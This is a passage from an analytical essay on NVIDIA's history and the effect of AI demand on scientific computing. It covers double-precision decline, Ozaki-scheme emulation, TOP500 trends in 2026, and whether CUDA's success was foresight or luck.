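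- **The 2026 categories:** in May 2026 NVIDIA (2026) replaced its five markets with two, Data Center and Edge Computing. Edge Computing combines gaming with workstations, cars, robots and other devices, so the table can give only an upper limit for gaming from FY2026 on.

The last of these changes did not affect the data-centre series. Our World in Data's *NVIDIA's quarterly revenue by market segment* (2026) compared eight quarters that NVIDIA reported under both sets of categories and found that Edge Computing equals the sum of the four older categories outside the data centre. It also notes that the quarters ending in January 2016 and January 2021 had 14 weeks instead of 13, which slightly inflates the figures for FY2016 and FY2021.

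In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, NVIDIA earned $107.6 billion from data centres, more than 300 times its data-centre revenue for all of FY2016. These were its first results since Huang stepped down as chief executive, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The larger part, $60.1 billion, came from what NVIDIA calls "hyperscale" customers, the public clouds and the biggest consumer internet companies, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The nearest equivalent in the FY2014 breakdown was "consumer web", with 6 percent. The other $47.5 billion came from what NVIDIA labels "AI Clouds, Industrial, & Enterprise". NVIDIA no longer reports supercomputing, the largest item in FY2014, separately.

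## What happened to scientific computing once AI paid for the chips?

Scientists got GPUs with much faster memory and low-precision arithmetic, but the double-precision speed of NVIDIA's GPUs stopped improving after 2022. A 2022 Hopper GPU can do 67 teraflops in double precision, while its 2026 successor, Rubin, can do 33. Supercomputing centres have responded by changing their methods, buying from AMD and, in China, using domestic processors.

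### The "killer app" for supercomputing

In November 2015 Jen-Hsun Huang told SC15, that year's main supercomputing conference, that "machine learning is high performance computing's first killer app for consumers". Feldman (2017) wrote in *Machine Learning is The Killer App for High Performance Computing*, on the TOP500 project's website, that the evidence had been sketchy in 2015 but Huang now looked only slightly ahead of his time. By March 2017 NVIDIA's share price had risen from about $30 to over $100, and almost every supercomputer vendor had an AI strategy.

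Feldman expected machine learning to make HPC mainstream. He saw that web companies could become important customers for supercomputing hardware, but he did not foresee that they might grow large enough for vendors to design the hardware for them instead. He cited a forecast by the analyst firm Tractica that yearly AI revenue would reach $36.8 billion by 2025. NVIDIA's data-centre revenue alone passed that figure in FY2024.

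At a conference in Germany in June 2017, Steve Oberlin, the chief technology officer of NVIDIA's Tesla business, described how neural networks might replace simulations. According to The Next Platform, he gave the example of weather programs, which would take years to restructure for GPUs and might then run three to five times faster. He suggested that a centre could instead train a network on the old program's output. NVIDIA stood to gain from this advice. One reader called the method "Monkeys with Typewriters", and several objected that nobody could verify such a network's answers.

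Dongarra, Reed and Gannon report in *Ride the Wave, Build the Future* that networks trained on 40 years of weather data now produce ten-day forecasts in seconds, and that these are competitive with forecasts from Europe's leading forecasting centre. But the networks fail outside the range of their training data and, unlike fine-grained simulations, cannot predict the emergence of tornadoes.

The field's first very large demonstrations ran in 2018 on Oak Ridge's Summit, which had Volta GPUs. One team trained a neural network to mark storms and other extreme weather in the output of climate simulations. Another searched for combinations of genes linked to chronic pain and opioid addiction. Both used the 16-bit arithmetic of Volta's tensor cores and passed 10¹⁸ operations per second, about four years before any machine on the TOP500 did so in double precision. The genomics team did this without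 a neural network. It rewrote its comparisons as matrix multiplications on small whole numbers, so low precision did not reduce accuracy, but few simulations of physical systems have inputs that simple.

### Double precision from 2008 to 2026

The table gives peak speeds for NVIDIA's main computing chips. It uses the speeds of matrix units such as tensor cores where they are faster, and leaves out the extra speed NVIDIA advertises for matrices with many zeros.

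| Chip | Double precision (teraflops) | Fastest low precision (teraflops) | Bits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GT200 (2008) | 0.078 | 0.93 | 32 | 12 |
| Fermi (2010) | 0.52 | 1.03 | 32 | 2 |
| Kepler K20X (2012) | 1.31 | 3.95 | 32 | 3 |
| Pascal P100 (2016) | 5.3 | 21 | 16 | 4 |
| Volta V100 (2017) | 7.5 | 120 | 16 | 16 |
| Ampere A100 (2020) | 19.5 | 312 | 16 | 16 |
| Hopper H100 (2022) | 67 | 1,980 | 8 | 30 |
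| Blackwell B200 (2024) | 37 | 9,000 | 4 | about 240 |
| Blackwell Ultra B300 (2025) | 1.2 | 14,000 | 4 | about 12,000 |
| Rubin (2026) | 33 | 35,000 | 4 | about 1,100 |

The Kepler figures come from The Next Platform (2022), the Hopper figures from Lockwood's *ISC'26 recap* (2026), and the last three rows from *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura, 2026).

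From Kepler to Rubin, double precision became 25 times faster and the fastest low precision almost 9,000 times faster. The second figure exaggerates the progress because Rubin's fastest format is 4-bit, and a 4-bit number can take only 16 values. It is fairer to compare speeds in the same format. From Pascal to Rubin, 16-bit arithmetic became about 190 times faster, reaching 4,000 teraflops, while double precision became six times faster.

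NVIDIA cut almost all double-precision performance from the B300. It had sold a card with weak double precision before, the K10 of 2012, which used gaming chips and was 24 times slower in double precision than in single. But later that year scientists could buy the K20X, which was faster in double precision than any earlier NVIDIA product. Rubin, the B300's successor, only returns to roughly the B200's level of double-precision performance.

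### Chip area and customers

A circuit that multiplies two numbers multiplies every digit of one by every digit of the other and adds up the results, much as in long multiplication, so its size grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant binary digits, a 16-bit number has 11, and the usual 8-bit format (FP8) has 4. By this count, one double-precision multiplier takes as much area as 23 16-bit multipliers or 176 8-bit ones. Real arithmetic units contain other circuits, so these ratios are only a guide. Still, any area that NVIDIA gives to double precision goes unused while a customer trains a neural network.

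The Next Platform pointed out that NVIDIA could build a GPU with lots of double precision and nothing else. Such a chip might have hundreds of customers a year, and each one might cost tens or even hundreds of thousands of dollars once the price included the design. Scientists still benefit when a larger market pays most of the design cost, as gamers once did. But gamers wanted 32-bit arithmetic, which was only one step from the 64-bit arithmetic scientists needed, while AI companies want 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic.

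Laboratories cannot outbid these customers. *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy has a $1 billion deal with AMD for two supercomputers. NVIDIA earned $1 billion from data centres about every 20 hours in the quarter that ended in October 2026.

### The Ozaki scheme

Software can partly make up for the missing circuits by combining many low-precision products into an accurate one. The simplest way is to cut each number into slices. To multiply 1,234 by 5,678 on a calculator that accepts only two-digit numbers, one can multiply 12 and 34 each by 56 and 78, shift the four results into place and add them to get exactly 7,006,652. Katsuhisa Ozaki of the Shibaura Institute of Technology and his colleagues developed this idea for matrices. In *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic*, Mukunoki (2025) applied it to 8-bit floating-point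 tensor cores.

Slicing is expensive because every slice of one number has to meet the slices of the other, so the work grows with roughly the square of the number of slices. A newer version, Ozaki-II, uses remainders instead. Uchino and colleagues describe it as follows:

1. The program multiplies each row of the first matrix and each column of the second by a suitable power of two and drops the fractions. Both matrices now contain only whole numbers.
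2. It chooses several divisors, no two of which share a factor, and replaces every entry with its remainder after division by the first of them. It repeats this for each of the other divisors.
3. The tensor cores multiply each pair of remainder matrices. The remainders are small enough for this step to be exact.
4. The program reconstructs the full product from the remainders and undoes the scaling.

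Step 4 relies on the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a program needs to compute 12 × 34 + 56 × 7, and the divisors are 7, 11 and 13. Using only remainders, it finds that the answer leaves 2 after division by 7, 8 after division by 11, and 7 after division by 13. The only number from 0 to 1,000 that fits all three is 800, the right answer. The range ends at 1,000 because 7 × 11 × 13 is 1,001, so larger results need more divisors.

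To match double precision using 8-bit integers on the tensor cores, the scheme needs 14 divisors, each requiring one matrix multiplication. But NVIDIA has also cut the integer speed of its chips, from 4,500 trillion operations per second on the B200 to 150 trillion on the B300 and 250 trillion on Rubin. Uchino and colleagues therefore adapted the scheme to FP8, which can represent every whole number exactly only from −16 to 16. Each remainder must therefore be split in two, so each of the 12 divisors this version needs takes three matrix multiplications, for a total of 36.

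### How fast and accurate is it?

Dividing the FP8 speed by 36 gives an upper limit for emulated double precision:

| GPU | FP8 (teraflops) | Emulated limit (teraflops) | Native (teraflops) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 4,500 | 125 | 37 | 3.4 |
| B300 | 4,500 | 125 | 1.2 | 104 |
| Rubin | 17,500 | 486 | 33 | 15 |

*FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) projects similar gains of about 3, 104 and 14 times. The projected gain on Rubin falls to about 7 times for large square matrices, because the GPU also has to split the inputs. That is close to the sixfold gain implied by NVIDIA's own figure of 200 teraflops for emulation on Rubin, reported in TechBriefly's *nvidia rubin gpus 200 teraflops fp64 from software emulation* (2026). The gain on the B300 is so large mainly because its native double precision is very slow.

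Splitting matters less for larger matrices, which need more arithmetic per number. Relative to the multiplication, splitting takes a hundred times as much work for matrices of 100 by 100 as for those of 10,000 by 10,000. Programs that multiply many small matrices therefore gain least from emulation. *Ozaki 2.5* (2026) describes an attempt to speed up splitting, while *EmuGEMM* (2026) combines steps of the emulation into single GPU programs.

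Accuracy depends on the inputs. The multiplications of remainders are exact, so the errors come from dropping fractions in step 1. Suppose a row contains 1 and 10⁻²⁰, and the matching column contains 1 and 10²⁰. Ordinary double precision correctly gives 1 × 1 + 10⁻²⁰ × 10²⁰ = 2. With 12 divisors, the emulation has room for about 16 decimal digits in each row and column, so it rounds the smaller number in each to zero and returns 0. More divisors would solve the problem but take longer.

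Few scientific matrices are this extreme, but a library must work for any that are. NVIDIA's engineers have tried to remove the risk with Automatic Dynamic Precision. *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores* (Schwarz, Bayraktar and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a way to make emulation both efficient and reliable.

According to TechBriefly, AMD's Nicholas Malaya objected in January 2026 that NVIDIA's emulation did not fully follow the standard for floating-point arithmetic, which also covers infinities, invalid results and the difference between positive and negative zero. He also said AMD's data showed that emulated matrices took about twice as much memory. NVIDIA's Dan Ernst acknowledged gaps but said the sign of zero was not critical for most HPC users and that NVIDIA had developed extra algorithms for other problems. AMD has a commercial interest because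 it sells the alternative, but the extra memory use is a practical objection, since many simulations already fill a GPU's memory.

Scientists can also solve equations in low precision and then correct the answer. The program quickly finds a rough solution, uses double precision to calculate how far it is from satisfying the equations, and solves for a correction, repeating this until the error is small enough. The TOP500 test forbids this method, but a companion test, HPL-MxP, allows it. In November 2026 El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reached 16.7 exaflops on HPL-MxP, according to Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026). This was 9.2 times its speed on the ordinary test, and the ratio for Frontier, at Oak Ridge, was 8.4. Both results were measured on complete machines, but the test's dense equations suit the method unusually well.

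### Simulations that do not multiply dense matrices

Emulation speeds up dense matrix multiplication, but most simulations spend much of their time on other calculations. *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (2026) examined 47 configurations of eleven scientific applications and benchmarks. Their double-precision work included grid updates, sums over many numbers and sparse algebra, most of which programmers cannot turn into dense matrix products.

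Defenders of the new chips answer that such programs spend their time waiting for memory anyway. Results on HPCG, the TOP500's other companion test, support this. HPCG solves sparse equations with the conjugate gradient method, and on it both El Capitan and China's LineShine, the fastest machine on the list, reach only about 1 percent of their Linpack speed. More arithmetic units would hardly help scientists running such programs, but they do benefit from the faster memory that AI customers have paid for. The memory bandwidth of NVIDIA's GPUs grew from 4.8 terabytes per second on the H200, a later Hopper model, to 22 on Rubin.

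But whether memory is the bottleneck depends on the chip as well as the program. Dividing double-precision speed by the rate at which memory delivers 64-bit numbers gives the arithmetic intensity at which the two limits meet:

| GPU | Double precision without tensor cores (teraflops) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Operations per number |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 33.5 | 4.8 | 56 |
| B300 | 1.2 | 7.7 | 1.2 |
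| Rubin | 33 | 22 | 12 |

The early GPGPU example of a heated metal plate needs three additions and one multiplication per cell. With a good cache, it reads one number and writes one for each cell, so it does two operations per number read or written. Memory limits its speed on Rubin, where it should run more than four times as fast as on the H200. On the B300, arithmetic limits it to at most 62 percent of the speed that memory would allow. A simulation that does 30 operations per number would be limited by memory on the H200 but by arithmetic on Rubin.

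*FP8 is All You Need* argues that emulating double-precision arithmetic adds essentially no time when memory is the bottleneck. But it relies on a GPU's native double-precision circuits for calculations that would spend too long converting numbers, so even this defence of emulation assumes that some of those circuits remain. Programs that follow irregular links through memory are harder still, because they have neither the dense blocks that tensor cores need nor the neighbouring addresses that let a GPU use its full bandwidth.

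Rubin is therefore a good chip for many simulations, while the B300 is a poor one for most. Chemistry programs that rely on large dense matrices could do well on either chip with emulation. Programs that do a lot of double-precision arithmetic per number in forms other than matrix multiplication could lose the most performance.

### Adapt or look elsewhere

Jack Dongarra, who helped create the TOP500, has warned scientists for several years that they no longer steer the computer industry. In a 2022 paper, Dongarra, Daniel Reed and Dennis Gannon argued that cloud companies' machines were already far larger than scientific supercomputers and increasingly used custom chips. They called for partnerships with those companies. A year later they added that cloud economics had changed the supply of hardware.

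In *Ride the Wave*, Dongarra and colleagues describe scientific computing as "a specialized, policy-driven niche" that depends on technology built for much larger markets. Laboratories used to influence designs by buying the first and largest machines, but they no longer can. Often they can't buy the best hardware, because Google, Amazon and Microsoft keep much of their own hardware to themselves. Dongarra and colleagues compare scientists who resist AI with those who once clung to vector supercomputers.

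But they want governments to fund large prototypes, at tens of millions of dollars each, so that scientists don't simply have to accept whatever AI companies leave them. They also want a national project to cut the energy needed for each trustworthy scientific result to about a hundredth. The paper is more persuasive about the economics than about these proposals, since it acknowledges that most scientific teams have fragmented funding and short time horizons, and that vendors are reluctant to design for them.

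NVIDIA is more positive about the same facts, saying that AI has given scientists faster chips and new methods. It pointed out that the share of the world's top 100 supercomputers using only CPUs fell from nearly 70 percent in 2019 to less than 15 percent in November 2025. For Rubin, it has gone back to advertising double precision. NVIDIA (2026) promised five petaflops of "native FP64" in a rack of 144 GPUs, alongside seven exaflops for AI. The slowest machine on the November 2026 TOP500 reached 2.857 petaflops, so a single rack could plausibly make the list.

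AI has also brought money to some centres. At a conference in June 2026, Lockwood found that European and Asian governments were planning AI machines that cost $500 million or more, partly because they feared losing access to American models. National supercomputing centres often have the only staff who can run such machines. Lockwood works for VAST Data, which sells storage for these machines, and he admitted that the trend was good for business. In the United States, by contrast, a $293 million call for research on AI in science had reportedly drawn 10,000 proposals. Divided equally among them, the money would buy about one GPU each.

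AI funding brings different priorities to scientific computing. Lockwood (2025) wrote in *SC'25 recap* that all the big new HPC systems announced that year put AI first, and that decision-makers who had to choose between AI and simulation were beginning to choose AI.

AMD plans a separate chip for laboratories. According to ADMIN Magazine's *SC25 Highlights*, its next generation will have two versions, the MI455X for AI and the MI430X for double precision. AMD builds the MI430X from chiplets, small pieces of silicon in one package. This probably makes a scientific version affordable, because AMD can change some pieces and keep the rest of the AI chip's design. AMD (2026) projected more than 200 teraflops of native double precision, about six times Rubin's speed. NVIDIA's figure for emulation is about the same, so the two chips might be about equally fast at multiplying large matrices. The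 MI430X would be faster at other calculations if memory could keep up. It is not due until 2027, and AMD's numbers are engineering estimates.

The LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen uses a Chinese processor called LX2 instead of GPUs. Each LX2 has 304 independent cores and a peak of 60.3 teraflops in double precision, close to a Hopper GPU's 67, and uses about the same power. In 16-bit arithmetic, the LX2 is only a quarter as fast as Hopper. The LX2 resembles the custom scientific processor that Bill Dally wanted in 2005, but it is far more flexible.

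LineShine shows that engineers can still build a competitive processor for simulation, but not that anyone can sell one profitably. Chinese centres had a reason to pay for their own chips because American export controls had cut them off from NVIDIA's best. Lockwood saw no sign that the LX2 would become a commercial product. Nobody has said who paid for it. Dongarra was told in China that no government money was involved, but Lockwood doubted this.

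### Purchases and the TOP500 in 2026

Laboratories have divided their orders for future machines between NVIDIA and AMD:

| Machine | Buyer | Main chips | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doudna | Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, US | NVIDIA Rubin | no date in NVIDIA's announcement |
| Blue Lion | Leibniz Supercomputing Centre, Germany | NVIDIA Rubin | 2027 |
| Mission, Vision, Veritas | Los Alamos National Laboratory, US | NVIDIA Rubin and Vera | no date in NVIDIA's announcement |
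| Discovery | Oak Ridge National Laboratory, US | AMD MI430X | 2028 |
| Alice Recoque | France, with European partners | AMD MI430X | no date in AMD's announcement |

Los Alamos chose NVIDIA even though it simulates nuclear weapons, so Rubin's modest double precision was not disqualifying even for a customer with demanding simulations. Oak Ridge used NVIDIA's GPUs in Titan and Summit but chose AMD for Frontier and now for Discovery. A laboratory would need about 30,000 Rubin GPUs, or 5,000 MI430Xs if AMD's projection holds, to reach a peak of one exaflops in native double precision.

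NVIDIA is also less dominant among the fastest existing machines than in AI. Five systems on the November 2026 list exceed one exaflops, and Компьютерное Обозрение's *Ефект плато в ексафлопсну еру. Що показав 68-й рейтинг TOP500* (2026) gives the chips and power consumption of the first four:

| Machine | Linpack speed (exaflops) | Main chips | Power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine, China | 2.198 | LX2 processors | 42.2 |
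| El Capitan, US | 1.809 | AMD | 29.7 |
| Frontier, US | 1.353 | AMD | 24.6 |
| Aurora, US | 1.012 | Intel | 38.7 |

The fifth, Germany's JUPITER, is the only one with NVIDIA GPUs. The first three use 16 to 20 megawatts per exaflops, which meets the efficiency target that DARPA's committee set in 2008 for a 2015 machine.

In May 2024, The Next Platform's *Top500 Supers* predicted "peak Nvidia" in both supercomputing and AI. At the time, 89 percent of the accelerated systems on the Top500 list used NVIDIA GPUs, but those systems supplied only about half of the peak performance. The forecast has held up poorly for AI, where NVIDIA's annual data-centre revenue quadrupled over the next two fiscal years. In supercomputing, the number of systems with NVIDIA GPUs also rose, from about 172 to 218 by November 2025, though AMD and LineShine hold the first three places.

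The November 2026 TOP500 list had only 27 new systems, the fewest since the list began in 1993, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026). ServerNews took this as a sign that the market had matured, while *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) linked it to AI data centres absorbing new hardware. Both explanations could be true, but interest in the field has not collapsed. More than 23,000 people attended that month's supercomputing conference, over 40 percent more than the year before (Lockwood, 2026, *SC'26 recap*).

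The list also leaves out most of the largest AI machines. Preparing a good Linpack run can take a week or more, and a company would have to stop training its models to do it. All 500 machines together reached 19.57 exaflops, the peak double-precision speed of about 290,000 Hopper GPUs. Epoch AI, cited in Открытые системы, estimates that five American cloud and internet companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

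## Was NVIDIA's position in AI foresight or luck?

Judging by what NVIDIA wrote before 2014, its leaders did not foresee that neural networks would become their main business. Years earlier, though, they had decided to make every GPU programmable and to look for people who would find uses for it. That decision put NVIDIA ahead of AMD, which had comparable chips, but it was mostly luck that one of those uses turned out to be so large.

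### Later accounts of foresight

Stephen Witt, whose book on Jen-Hsun Huang, *The Thinking Machine*, came out in 2025, tells the best-known version of the story in Air Mail. In early 2013 Bryan Catanzaro showed NVIDIA's software team a prototype library for neural networks, and the team panned it. He then went to Huang, who spent a weekend reading about AI. By the middle of the year Huang had written "OIALO" on a whiteboard, for "Once in a Lifetime Opportunity", and called the project the most important in the company's history. Greg Estes, a vice president, recalled that an email one Friday evening said everything was going to deep learning, and that "we were an AI company" by Monday morning.

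The part about Catanzaro is plausible, since he co-wrote the 2013 Stanford paper and, later, the one on cuDNN. Estes's line is harder to reconcile with what NVIDIA told its shareholders. The company did not mention machine learning when it reported its results in February 2014, and that spring it opened its annual review by calling itself "the world leader in visual computing". Huang may well have changed his mind in 2013 and changed his public language a year or two later. But even Witt, who admires Huang's speed, writes that Huang knew little about AI before that weekend. By then, CUDA had been out for more than six years and some months had passed since AlexNet's win.

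Ian Buck's work is the best evidence for earlier foresight. He helped train a neural network on a GPU for the 2005 paper and then ran the software side of CUDA, so at least one important person at NVIDIA knew that neural networks suited GPUs. But NVIDIA left them out of the uses it listed for CUDA in 2006 and out of its 2009 market estimate. The breakfast with Andrew Ng that Bill Dally describes took place in 2010 at the earliest.

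In *The Great Flip*, NVIDIA claims that Huang "saw what was coming" at the 2016 supercomputing conference. By then the company's data-centre revenue was already more than doubling within the year, so seeing it took little foresight. Huang also said at the conference that deep learning had come along "like Thor's hammer falling from the sky", which sounds as if it surprised him. The Next Platform's *Nvidia CEO's "Hyper-Moore's Law" Vision for Future Supercomputers*, written at the same event, suggested that NVIDIA "might not have seen it coming to this extent" when it supplied the GPUs for Titan.

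Some of Huang's memories match earlier records. In 2023 he told Sequoia Capital's podcast *Crucible Moments* about a quantum chemist in Taiwan who opened a closet full of GeForce cards, cooled by house fans, and said he could now do his work within his lifetime. NVIDIA had printed nearly the same story, about a quantum physicist, in its 2010 annual review. Huang was paying attention to what scientists did with gaming cards, but he did not yet see AI among those uses. In early 2011 he summed up his strategy for reporters as "go parallel, go mobile and go ARM", according to VentureBeat's *Never say die* (2011). The long interview is mostly about phones, tablets and operating systems, and it mentions artificial intelligence only as one of the tasks a video game runs alongside sound and physics.

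### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) made a more precise case for luck, arguing that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Deep learning is one of her main examples. Researchers had worked out the basic methods by the 1980s, but CPUs were too slow for researchers to demonstrate what the networks could do. Hooker calls the years that followed "lost decades" and says they ended through a "hardware fluke", when chips designed for games turned out to suit neural networks.

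The early GPU papers fit this argument well, because the chip influenced which methods the researchers used. In 2005 Steinkraus and his co-authors passed over other learning methods because they were less suited to a GPU, and in 2013 Coates and his colleagues rearranged Google's network to suit the chip.

In an essay for SIGARCH, an association of computer architects, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind describe how the effect reinforces itself. Chips favour matrix multiplication, methods built on it come to dominate, and manufacturers then design chips even more specialized for it. They also give a reply associated with the computer scientist Rich Sutton, that the methods which make the best use of growing computing power win in the end. On that view, deep learning won fairly because it kept improving when people ran it on bigger machines.

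*GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture* (2023) criticizes *The Hardware Lottery* more directly, though its author admits to overstating the case for effect. It argues that brains and neural networks work on the same principles and that GPUs are designed as they are for physical reasons, so the match is no accident. If that is right, researchers would eventually have used highly parallel chips, whoever made them. But one of the essay's own examples supports Hooker. Many weights in a trained network are probably unnecessary, since programmers can remove them and the network still works, but researchers keep them because GPUs handle large dense matrices so much better than sparse ones. The hardware therefore influenced the structure of neural networks, even if it didn't decide their success.

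Hooker concedes that her argument is hard to test because nobody can rerun history with different chips to see which methods would have won. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) therefore claims only that the lottery changed which ideas became cheap and convenient enough to dominate research, not that it proved other designs superior. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also direct the design of hardware. NVIDIA, for example, built its 2017 tensor cores for people who were already training networks on its GPUs.

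The lottery explains why a gaming chip was ready when neural network researchers needed one, but not why they chose NVIDIA's, since ATI, and later AMD, made similar chips.

### Why NVIDIA and not AMD?

The first neural-network experiments used both ATI and NVIDIA cards. In 2005 an ATI card trained a network about twice as fast as an NVIDIA card, though its 24-bit numbers made the result less accurate. Huang said in 2026 that researchers had come to NVIDIA's chips because of their 32-bit arithmetic, and this experiment supports him. But AMD's later cards also had 32-bit arithmetic, and the groups at Stanford, Lugano and Toronto all still used NVIDIA's.

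By late 2009 AMD was not behind NVIDIA in hardware. A reader commenting on Shimpi's article about Fermi noted that AMD's Radeon HD 5870, a gaming card, delivered over 500 gigaflops in double precision, against around 80 for NVIDIA's GT200. NVIDIA reached that level only when it shipped Fermi in 2010. In 2012 AMD's $500 Radeon HD 7970 had more memory bandwidth than an NVIDIA Tesla that cost six times as much. Even so, 50 of the 62 accelerated machines on the November 2012 TOP500 list used NVIDIA's chips.

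The companies differed more in software. Both had started from work at Stanford, but NVIDIA hired Buck and replaced Brook with a language that it designed together with the chip, while AMD stayed with Brook for years. Peddie (2017) writes in *How Did We Ever Live without GPUs?* that Stanford researchers founded PeakStream, a start-up that wrote software for computing on GPUs, and that AMD supported it. Google bought PeakStream in 2007 and absorbed it. AMD, Peddie writes, "was distracted with other demands, and moved on." One sentence by an analyst ten years later is weak evidence of AMD's reasons, but AMD kept relying on outsiders for its software, first a university, then a start-up, and later OpenCL.

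OpenCL is a framework for parallel programs that Apple developed and handed to an industry group. It was attractive because the same program could run on chips from different makers. The reader who had compared the two brands' double precision also quoted a test site that saw "little reason to use proprietary frameworks like CUDA or STREAM" (AMD's own system) once OpenCL drivers were out. But a company that improved a shared standard could not keep the benefit to itself, so AMD had less reason to invest in OpenCL than NVIDIA had to invest in CUDA.

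NVIDIA kept spending on CUDA while it was losing money. When it reported a quarterly loss of $147.7 million in February 2009, it also announced that the Indian company Wipro would help businesses adapt their software to CUDA, and that National Taiwan University had joined the universities of Illinois and Utah as a CUDA Center of Excellence (NVIDIA, 2009). In its 2010 annual review, it counted 60,000 active developers and more than 300 universities teaching CUDA in 39 countries. A graduate student who wanted to try neural networks on a GPU could probably find a course, a software library and someone nearby who knew CUDA.

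NVIDIA probably tried harder than AMD because it did not sell CPUs and so had more need of a new market. Huang told reporters in 2011 that making an Intel-compatible processor was pointless, since Intel already sold one at every price from $10 to $1,000. Mark Stevens, who joined NVIDIA's board in 1993, recalled on the Sequoia podcast that growth in the PC market was flattening. The board feared that NVIDIA would stay "boxed into the PC gaming market", always fighting Intel, unless it created a new market. The company had these reasons to expand whether or not anyone there knew about neural networks.

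### What did CUDA cost?

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2026 (*Transcript for Jensen Huang*), Huang called putting CUDA on GeForce cards close to an existential threat. He said it raised the company's costs by 50 percent when its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products, was 35 percent. Gamers would not pay more for a feature they didn't use, so CUDA "completely consumed" the gross profit, and the company's market value fell from perhaps $6–8 billion to about $1.5 billion.

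The arithmetic is consistent. With a 35 percent margin, products that sell for $100 cost $65 to make. Half as much again is $97.50, which leaves $2.50. But NVIDIA never reported a margin anywhere near that in these years. The first four rows below come from NVIDIA's *Form 10-Q* (2009) and NVIDIA's *Form 10-Q for the Quarter Ended May 2, 2010* (2010), and the last two from its annual reviews:

| Period | Gross margin | Research and development |
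|---|---|---|
| Quarter to October 2008 | 41.0% | – |
| Quarter to April 2009 | 28.6% | $302 million |
| Quarter to October 2009 | 43.4% | $198 million |
| Quarter to May 2010 | 45.6% | $218 million |
| Quarter to January 2011 | 48.1% | – |
| FY2013 | 52.0% | – |

Huang might have meant that the 35 percent margin already included the cost of CUDA. If so, the products would have cost about $43 without it, and NVIDIA's margin would have been 57 percent, well above anything in the table. (Even the 52.0 percent of FY2013 includes about three points from Intel's licence payments.) The margin also rose by almost 15 points within six months in 2009, while NVIDIA kept putting CUDA on its cards. Something other than CUDA, very likely the recession, must have caused most of these swings.

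The market value of $1.5 billion also looks wrong. NVIDIA had roughly 550 million shares in early 2009, so the stock would have had to trade below $3. Its low in the crash of November 2008 was about $6, which put the company's value at a little over $3 billion. That was still a steep fall, but most of the stock market was falling at the time.

NVIDIA does not appear to have published how much of its chips' area CUDA took up, but the size of the shared memory gives a rough minimum. The G80 had 16 multiprocessors, each with 16 kilobytes of shared memory, for a total of about 2.1 million bits. On-chip memory usually takes six transistors per bit, so this memory would have used about 12.6 million transistors, less than 2 percent of the chip's 681 million. The same calculation for Fermi, including its new caches, gives about 88 million out of 3 billion, or 3 percent. Double precision, error correction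 and extra control circuits would add to that, probably by a lot in Fermi. But for CUDA to raise the cost of a chip by half, it would have had to account for about a third of the finished product.

The engineers' time may have cost more than the silicon. NVIDIA spent around $200 million a quarter on research and development in late 2009 and 2010, but did not say how much went to CUDA. *Raking in the Chips*, a review of Witt's book and Tae Kim's *The Nvidia Way* (2024) in the Claremont Review of Books, says Huang directed "billions" toward CUDA. At $200 million a quarter, the company would have spent $4.8 billion on all its research and development from 2007 to 2012. Even $2 billion for CUDA would be about two fifths of that, a large share for a company that still had to release new graphics chips every year.

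The review also says that board members "nearly mounted a coup" over a product that only a few hundred people downloaded each year. That figure is far too low, since NVIDIA counted about 700,000 downloads by the end of 2010. Stevens also remembers the board wanting a new market. Board members may still have revolted, because shareholders had reason to be impatient. TechPowerUp reported that NVIDIA lost $30 million in FY2009 and $68 million in FY2010.

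Outsiders at the time complained mostly about NVIDIA's position in the PC market, not its spending on GPU computing. VentureBeat wrote in 2011 that analysts had long predicted that chips combining a CPU with graphics would squeeze NVIDIA out of the PC, and that they criticized the company for not having a CPU of its own. The sharpest public remark about the spending on GPU computing came from Shimpi, a journalist, who said NVIDIA seemed to be building GPUs for a world that didn't exist.

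### A bet on unknown uses

In the 2026 interview, Huang's account of his motives is more modest and more believable than his account of the costs. He said that developers choose the platform with the most users, so NVIDIA put CUDA into every PC it could reach, "whether customers use it or not", and went to the universities. He expected that "eventually something amazing will happen". Until then, he hoped to earn better margins on workstations and supercomputers. The Claremont review, drawing on Kim and Witt, calls this a "talent search".

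These descriptions all date from after NVIDIA's success. In its documents from the time, NVIDIA discussed oil, medicine and physics, and did not say it was counting on a use nobody had thought of. But its behaviour fits the descriptions, because a company that only wanted to sell to oil firms and weapons laboratories would not have needed CUDA on a cheap gaming card.

Whether such a bet makes sense can be worked out with a simple example. All the numbers in it are invented:

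- CUDA costs $150 million a year for six years, or $900 million in total.
- There is a 40 percent chance that developers take it up. If they do, the known customers bring in $1 billion of profit before that cost. If they don't, the company gives up after three years.
- There is a 5 percent chance that developers take it up and one of them also finds a use that brings in another $20 billion.

| Outcome | Chance | Result | Chance × result |
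|---|---|---|---|
| Developers ignore CUDA | 60% | −$450 million | −$270 million |
| Only the known customers buy | 35% | +$100 million | +$35 million |
| A large new market appears | 5% | +$20,100 million | +$1,005 million |
| **Expected value** | | | **+$770 million** |

Without the new market, the expected value would be −$230 million, so the known customers do not justify the project. A 1.15 percent chance of the $20 billion is enough to make up the difference. If the company could not stop early and had to pay for all six years, it would need a 2.5 percent chance. In this example, a sensible manager still loses $450 million more often than not.

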